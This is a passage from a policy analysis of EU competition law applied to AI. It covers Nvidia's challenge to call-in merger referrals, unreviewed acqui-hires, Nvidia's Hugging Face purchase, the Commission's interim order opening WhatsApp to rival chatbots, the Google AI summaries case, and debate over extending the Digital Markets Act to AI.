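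The Commission can rely on the Court of Justice's judgment, which barred referrals from authorities that had no power over a deal. Italian law gave Italy's authority power over this one. On the day of the judgment, Vestager said that the Commission would go on accepting referrals from states with jurisdiction, according to IEU Monitoring's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024). Weil notes that the Court also described Article 22 as mainly a way to spare companies from several national reviews. Companies would face those reviews if states could call deals in but not refer them.

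Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition authority, called that prospect a "huge headache" (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). He also said call-in powers were good for business, because Ireland and other countries had raised their ordinary thresholds when they introduced them. He expected Ireland's higher thresholds to remove about half of its roughly 100 yearly merger reviews.

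Boyce and Crofts reported that nine countries support the Commission in court against Nvidia and Chamber of Progress: Norway and eight EU states (Belgium, France, Greece, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain). Five of the nine had also asked for the Illumina review. Only Italy and Latvia appear on Weil's list of authorities with call-in powers, so most of the nine are defending a route they could not use themselves when the case began.

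The General Court heard the case on 11 and 12 March 2026. Nvidia called the referral another "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers (MLex, *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*). The judges asked why Nvidia had not contested the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The question matters because the General Court can hear a complaint about Article 22, but a complaint that Italy's law is too vague may belong in an Italian court. The judges' questions are only weak evidence of how they will rule.

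The General Court is due to give judgment in the case on 16 December 2026, and the losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, wrongly says that the Court of Justice will give the December judgment.

### The acqui-hires that nobody reviewed

Large technology companies kept making deals like Microsoft's. Three US senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, listed several when they asked the American authorities to act in their *Letter to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission*. In June 2025 the founder of Scale AI, which supplies training data, left for Meta as part of a $14.3 billion deal. In July Google hired executives from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, in a $2.4 billion deal. Nvidia later licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its top executives for $20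 billion.

No EU authority appears to have reviewed any of the three. The charge of inaction is stronger here than it was over Inflection, because the Commission had already explained how hiring staff and licensing technology could together amount to a concentration, and by June 2026 nine member states had call-in powers. In the US, the Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had designed the Groq deal to avoid a merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

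But the Commission could not have started a merger review on its own. A member state with power over the deal had to act first, and Gray said that nearly every country with a call-in power, other than Italy, had used it only once. Some of the deals may also have fallen outside merger law. An important part of the Commission's reasoning on Inflection was that the company gave up its old business. A start-up that loses its leaders but keeps its products and customers is harder to treat as a merger. The Commission could have encouraged states with call-in powers to look at these deals, but it has not said publicly whether it did.

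### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's next takeover is much larger. On 3 September 2026 it confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share open AI models and data, for $12.93 billion. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, the price is about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million, or about €130 million.

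The Commission almost certainly has no automatic right to review Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face. Nvidia easily meets its side of the EU thresholds, but Hugging Face does not. The main test requires each of two firms to have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU, nearly twice what Hugging Face earns worldwide. The alternative test requires more than €100 million, which Hugging Face could reach only if more than three-quarters of its sales were in the EU. It would also need more than €25 million in each of three member states. About half its staff work in Paris, but the thresholds depend on where customers are.

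Germany's deal-value test looks like another promising route, because the price is nearly 30 times the €400 million minimum. Hugging Face would still need substantial operations in Germany, which is more plausible for a site that developers use everywhere than it was for Pi. A state with jurisdiction under a fixed threshold like this can refer the deal to the Commission without using a call-in power, so this route does not depend on the outcome of Nvidia's lawsuit. Nvidia could also ask for a single EU review if at least three member states could examine the deal.

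| Route to a review of Hugging Face | If the Commission wins in court | If Nvidia wins its argument on call-ins |
|---|---|---|
| A state with jurisdiction under its ordinary thresholds refers the deal | Available | Available |
| A state calls the deal in and refers it | Available | Closed unless an appeal succeeds |
| States call the deal in and review it themselves | Available, but a referral is simpler | Available, with separate national reviews |
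| An authority uses Article 102 after the takeover | Available if nobody reviewed the deal as a merger | Same, and more likely to matter |

Nvidia could also win only on its second argument. The Court might then leave call-in referrals lawful and require states to make them sooner.

The last route in the table comes from the Court of Justice's Towercast judgment, which lets authorities challenge a dominant firm's unreviewed takeover as an abuse. The Commission's finding in Run:ai that Nvidia was probably dominant would help it make such a case against Nvidia. But undoing a completed takeover is much harder than stopping one in advance.

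Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. If Nvidia wins in December, an appeal is unlikely to restore the call-in route in time. The Illumina appeal took more than two years, and appeals do not normally suspend a judgment.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised to keep Hugging Face open to all models, clouds and computing platforms, and MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will become the central issue in any review. Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate the purchase. According to Bologa, they argue that Nvidia could steer Europe's open-source developers towards its own chips, replacing Europe's dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign hardware. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control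 of a "fundamental distribution point for AI", in the words of a Reuters report quoted by Stan.

In favour of the deal, Ossowski argues in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* that open models let small European companies and governments build AI systems without depending on closed suppliers. That is a good reason to value Hugging Face, but it supports the takeover only if Nvidia keeps the platform open to its competitors, which a public promise does not guarantee. Instead of blocking the deal or allowing it unconditionally, an authority with jurisdiction could make the promise a binding condition of approval.

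The Run:ai clearance is of limited help to Nvidia on the substance. The Commission approved that deal largely because Run:ai was a minor supplier and customers had good alternatives. Hugging Face is the leading platform of its kind, and an investigation would have to establish how easily developers could switch to another.

### What the new merger guidelines can change

The Commission published a draft of its new merger guidelines on 30 April 2026, and most of the available commentary concerns that draft, not the final version announced in December. According to A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined*, the draft listed six kinds of harm beyond the traditional ones, including the loss of a potential competitor, the loss of innovation and the "entrenchment" of a dominant position. Civil society groups had alleged something close to entrenchment over Run:ai. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft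 EC Merger Guidelines* (2026) explains that one of the draft's five aims was to tighten the rules for acquisitions by dominant companies.

The draft also gave companies more ways to defend a deal. Its proposed "innovation shield" would make it easier for start-ups and small innovative companies to win approval, according to Mondaq's *A new playbook for M&A in the EU*. Skadden's *EC’s Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026) advised companies to gather evidence of a merger's benefits early. Mondaq's *The Draft Revised EU Merger Guidelines* doubted that much would change in practice, because the Commission would probably still demand strong proof of those benefits.

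The main limit on the Commission's review of acqui-hires and minority stakes is its jurisdiction, which guidelines cannot widen. Its draft revised merger guidelines included a framework for assessing non-controlling stakes, but that would not bring a partnership like Microsoft's with OpenAI under review. An acqui-hire can count as a merger, as Inflection did, but it still needs to meet the thresholds or come through a valid referral. Campaigners want a presumption against acquisitions by dominant firms, a demand that SOMO's *Prevent Big Tech's takeover of genAI* repeats, but the draft did not adopt one. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* points out that the legal test stayed the same.

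Closing the gap would take legislation. Weil expects a defeat in the Nvidia case to increase calls for lower EU thresholds or a rewritten Article 22. Another model is for thresholds to depend on the value of a deal, as they do in Germany and Austria, where such tests had brought in around 130 cases by the time of Noerr's *Aqui-hire*. Andreas Mundt, the head of the Bundeskartellamt, wants to lower the German threshold to €300 million and to count a target's potential business in Germany as well as its current operations. The second change might have allowed Germany to review the Inflection deal. Noerr objects that it could also make the threshold less predictable, and the Court of Justice sought to protect predictability in Illumina.

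## Conduct cases since December 2025: too slow, or too much?

Article 102 applies without turnover thresholds or a change of control, so the gaps in merger law do not limit it. In December 2025 the Commission used it to open formal cases against Meta, over access to WhatsApp, and against Google, over AI summaries in search. Campaigners who had accused the Commission of inaction welcomed both cases, while Meta accused it of overreach. Critics still called the Commission slow, but now because of how long the cases took.

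### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. Meta designed it for customer service, but AI developers also used it to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way.

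On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. Developers of assistants already using it had until 15 January 2026 to leave. A travel agent could still use AI to answer its customers, but only Meta, whose Meta AI stayed in the app, could offer an assistant as the product itself. Meta said the chatbots sent too many messages and needed a different kind of support.

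Three small developers complained to the Commission. The Irish Sun's *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access* identifies them as The Interaction Company of California (which makes the assistant Poke), the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish competitor. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 4 December 2025 and sent Meta a statement of objections on 9 February 2026, saying it intended to impose interim measures.

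Meta replied on 2 March, and two days later it replaced the ban with a fee. El Output's *WhatsApp opens the door to rival AI chatbots in Europe* put the fee at between €0.049 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. At those rates, a user who received ten replies a day would cost an AI company about €15 to €40 a month. Few developers could recover that from a free chatbot. *Meta’s chatbot solution in EU, Brazil perpetuates competition problems, AI rivals say* (Hirst and Crofts, 2026) reported that Meta's competitors strongly criticised the plan.

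The Commission agreed with them. In April it sent Meta a second set of objections, which treated the fee as equivalent to the ban (European Commission, *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*, 2026). It also extended the case to Italy, which it had left out because the Italian authority was running its own investigation. In May Meta offered a month of free access (Hancock, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*), but this did not change the outcome.

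### The order of 9 June 2026

The Commission gave Meta five working days to readmit rival assistants on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, when access was free. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case. Teresa Ribera, Vestager's successor as competition chief, set an outer limit of June 2029 in her *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

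The Meta order is only the second interim measures order under the current antitrust regulation, which has applied since 2004. The Commission adopted the first, against Broadcom, less than seven years earlier, on 16 October 2019, according to teaching slides from the College of Europe. HSF Kramer's *A first in 20 years* (2019) described the Broadcom order that month, and Ribera also gave the year as 2019. Some news reports, including the Irish Sun's, wrongly called the Meta order the Commission's first use of interim measures in 17 years, probably because the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) dates the Broadcom order to 2009.

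The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. In it, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

The finding of irreparable harm depends on timing. The market for AI assistants is young enough for small companies to challenge large ones, and WhatsApp could bring them users. If Meta AI were the only assistant on WhatsApp throughout a long investigation, it could gain a lead that a later decision would not reverse. Kirkwood cites a study for DG Competition which found that such investigations take almost four years on average.

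This reasoning is more convincing for Poke than for ChatGPT. A start-up with little money may not survive four years without an important route to customers, whereas OpenAI can reach people through its own app and website. The Commission did not need to show that every rival would suffer equally, because the legal test concerns harm to competition. But the finding is still a forecast about a fast-changing market, and Meta can challenge it on that basis.

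### Was it overreach?

Meta said the Commission had let "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory over-reach subsidised by the many European companies that pay" (The Irish Times, *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, 2026).

Meta is right that OpenAI benefits. Ribera said that half the complainants were American AI companies, and offered this as proof that the Commission was not protecting European ones. Meta's complaint about subsidy is weaker. Its fee for AI providers applied to "service messages", whereas it earns money from other businesses through message templates for purposes such as marketing. The order restores the terms that Meta had chosen, and Ribera stressed that it requires no new engineering.

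Free access is harder to defend over three years than over a few months. The Interaction Company, which makes Poke, was "very happy" with the order but did not insist on free access. Ferrari and Crofts (2026), in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*, reported two days after the order that Poke was returning and that the company would accept "reasonable" charges, preferably per user instead of per message. The Commission could in theory have ordered Meta to offer a reasonable price, but it would then have had to decide what was reasonable before finishing its investigation. Restoring the old terms avoided that, but Meta can't recover the lost fees from its rivals if it eventually wins.

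Not all other countries have insisted on free access. Meta's price page for developers, *WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), listed a charge for AI providers' messages in Brazil in October 2026 but none in Türkiye.

The main academic objection concerns the legal test for refusing access. Under the Court of Justice's 1998 Bronner judgment, a dominant company generally had to share its infrastructure only if rivals could not do without it and a refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from them. In the 2025 Android Auto case, about Google's software for cars, the Court did not apply those conditions to a platform that its owner had opened to others. Wolters Kluwer's *The Roman Holiday of Denial of Access* explains that a refusal can now be abusive if access makes a rival's product more attractive and the refusal hinders competition.

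The article was about Italy's case against Meta and predates the EU order, but the Commission uses the same reasoning, describing the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure "previously open to third parties". The article warns that dominant companies may conclude that they are safer if they never open their platforms. That would harm developers who might otherwise have gained access. The article also gives a reason to think the harm would be limited. Platforms become more valuable as more groups use them, so their owners have a commercial motive to stay open.

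The main case could depend on whether the Commission must prove that access was indispensable. If it must, Meta's claim that the API is not a key distribution channel for chatbots would be a strong defence, because assistants also reach people through apps and websites. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* (2026) considers indispensability one of the decisive questions for the final decision, but accepts that the threshold is lower when a company withdraws access it has already given. On Wolters Kluwer's reading of Android Auto, the Commission would not have to prove indispensability at all.

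Meta's lawyers, Slaughter and May (2026), confirm that it appealed to the General Court in August 2026. Ferrari and Hirst (2026), in *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*, called the challenge a test of the Commission's rare use of its power to order interim measures. No ruling appears to have come by early December. The most worrying precedent for the Commission is its 2001 order against IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data. Steptoe recounts that the court suspended that order within months because it seriously doubted the legal assessment and did not think the harm irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order.

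### Fast for the Commission, slow beside Italy

The Open Markets Institute, which had predicted that the Commission would regret clearing Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, called the February objections a "landmark decision". Its European director, Max von Thun, said the Commission deserved credit for moving "exceptionally fast". He said this before Meta introduced its fee and four months before the order.

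One of the complainants took the opposite view, arguing that quicker action in Italy and Brazil had exposed the Commission's delays, Kirkwood reports. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* likewise found the Commission "lagging behind" several national authorities. The Italian Competition Authority was already investigating how Meta had built its assistant into WhatsApp. According to its *A576* (2025), it added the new terms to that case, started an interim procedure on 26 November 2025 and issued its order in December. The interim procedure took five weeks at most, whereas the Commission needed 187 days from opening its case.

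Both descriptions are accurate. Six months is quick for the Commission, whose investigations usually take years, but the ban or the fee was in force across most of Europe for five of those months.

BEUC's December 2025 proposal to relax the EU's test for interim measures addresses this delay, and it has some support inside the Commission. The study for DG Competition quotes a case manager and a practising lawyer among those who found the standard of "serious and irreparable harm" too burdensome.

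The dates of the Meta case suggest that a lower standard of harm would have solved only part of the problem. It might have shortened the 67 days the Commission took to issue its first objections. But 97 of the 187 days came after Meta had replaced its ban with a fee, which meant the Commission had to assess a different policy, send new objections and let Meta respond. A company can delay a case by changing its conduct under any standard of harm. To prevent this, the EU would need a procedure that let the Commission extend its existing objections to a new policy with the same effect, while still giving the company a chance to reply.

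### Google's AI summaries

Google shows AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, and offers a chatbot-like version of search called AI Mode. Both draw on publishers' websites. In July 2025 a group of independent publishers complained to the Commission that readers who got their answer from Google no longer visited the sites that supplied it. They said publishers could not keep their work out of the AI-written answers without also disappearing from ordinary search results, and they asked for interim measures.

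The Commission opened an investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. According to the Open Markets Institute's *The European Commission Launches Aggressive Enforcement Actions to Protect AI Competition*, the Commission is asking whether Google should have paid publishers and YouTube creators for their content or let them refuse its use. It is also asking whether Google unfairly prevents rival AI developers from training their models on YouTube videos. The institute welcomed the case and said Google's conduct threatened the finances of independent publishers. Google replied that the complaint risked stifling innovation in a competitive market.

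In summer 2026 the Commission sent a questionnaire about an opt-out Google had offered publishers, which suggests it was considering whether the opt-out would meet its concerns. The Commission does not appear to have brought charges by early December, a year after opening the case.

The UK's CMA moved first. In June 2026 it imposed requirements on Google over the use of publishers' content in AI search features.

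| Case | Legal power | Formal start | First binding order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, WhatsApp | National interim measures | November 2025 | December 2025 |
| Commission, WhatsApp | Interim measures under Article 102 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| CMA, Google's AI search features | Conduct requirements for a designated firm | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| Commission, Google's AI search features and YouTube | Article 102 | December 2025 | None by early December 2026 |

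Much of the gap comes from the law. Under an act that took effect in January 2025, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then write rules for it, without proving that the company has broken any law. The CMA began examining Google's search business that month, designated the company in October 2025 and proposed the publisher rules in January 2026. The process took about 17 months, so the Commission, after 12 months, was not yet slower overall. The Commission also has a broader case to prove, because it covers YouTube, which falls outside the CMA's designation for search. That case may end with a fine for past conduct.

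But the difference in powers does not fully excuse the Commission, because it also has a law that works by designation, the DMA, which has applied to Google Search since 2024. One provision requires gatekeepers to give business users access to their search engines on fair and non-discriminatory terms. In November 2025 the Commission relied on it to open a separate case about Google's demotion of publishers' pages. It could have tried a similar argument over AI Overviews, though the outcome would have been uncertain, because the DMA's duties are fixed in its text, whereas the CMA can draft a requirement to fit the problem.

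The Commission's choice not to order interim measures against Google is easier to defend. In the Meta case, the Commission could restore terms that had worked until a few months earlier. Google had never offered publishers a separate choice about AI summaries, so the Commission would have had to design one. Damages can also usually make up for lost advertising revenue, although they would do little for a publisher that closed before receiving them.

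### The charge of political delay

Some critics think the Commission delays cases because it fears the US government. In May 2026 civil society groups wrote to the Commission about its failure to fine Google in a DMA case opened in March 2024. The Irish Times reported in June that the expected fines were politically sensitive because President Trump had attacked the EU's treatment of American companies. The Commission imposed fines totalling €890 million in July.

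These fines concerned Google's treatment of its own services in search results and its rules on app developers directing customers to offers outside its Play store. They had nothing to do with AI and are relevant here only as evidence of how the Commission behaves under political pressure.

The DMA requires the Commission to try to finish such cases within 12 months, and this one took about 28. Trade tensions may have delayed the decision, but so may negotiations with Google over changes to its services, and the timing of the fines is consistent with either explanation. The Meta order is evidence against a broader claim that the Commission would not confront American companies. The Commission adopted it while the Google fines were still pending, and Ribera said she would use the power again in similar circumstances. However, an order to restore access may be politically easier than a fine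 of several hundred million euros.

### Should the DMA cover AI?

The DMA was supposed to make long investigations less necessary, and WhatsApp is one of the services it covers. Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission could have used it against Meta. Steptoe says none of the DMA's duties properly fitted. The duty to make messaging services work together, for example, benefits rival messaging services, not AI assistants. Wolters Kluwer argues that Meta's ban fell "precisely" within Article 6(6), which stops gatekeepers from restricting users' ability to switch between services they reach through the platform.

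The wording of Article 6(6) of the DMA supports Wolters Kluwer's view, since people did reach ChatGPT through WhatsApp. But Article 102 was the safer choice for an urgent order, because the Commission could rely on the recent Android Auto judgment. Under Article 6(6), it would have had to defend a new reading of the DMA.

The broader dispute is whether the law should name AI services directly. Open Future, a European think tank that works on open access to digital resources, wants the DMA extended to AI, and the CCIA opposes this. The DMA has no category for generative AI, so an extension would let the Commission designate a leading chatbot or AI model without first deciding whether it fits an existing category, such as search engines or virtual assistants.

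The strongest argument for extending the DMA is that a company such as OpenAI could become as powerful as a gatekeeper through AI alone, and the present rules may not cover it. The argument against is that the DMA's duties came from years of antitrust cases about established platforms, and regulators have no comparable experience with AI models. They could set fixed rules for a market whose leaders change from year to year. Companies may also respond by withholding products. Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform* reports that Apple blamed the DMA in June for delaying its new Siri AI in the EU. The Commission rejected the accusation, which Apple has an obvious interest in making.

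The Commission's 2026 review of the DMA did not settle the matter. The Commission can use a review to recommend a new category of service, but only the European Parliament and the Council can amend the law to add one.

In July 2026, the Commission used the existing DMA to adopt measures on how rival AI assistants work with Google's Android operating system, about six months after starting the procedure. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* compares these measures with the Meta order. Both took about the same time, but the Android measures do not depend on a later finding of abuse. That makes the DMA the better tool for assistants that need access to an existing platform.
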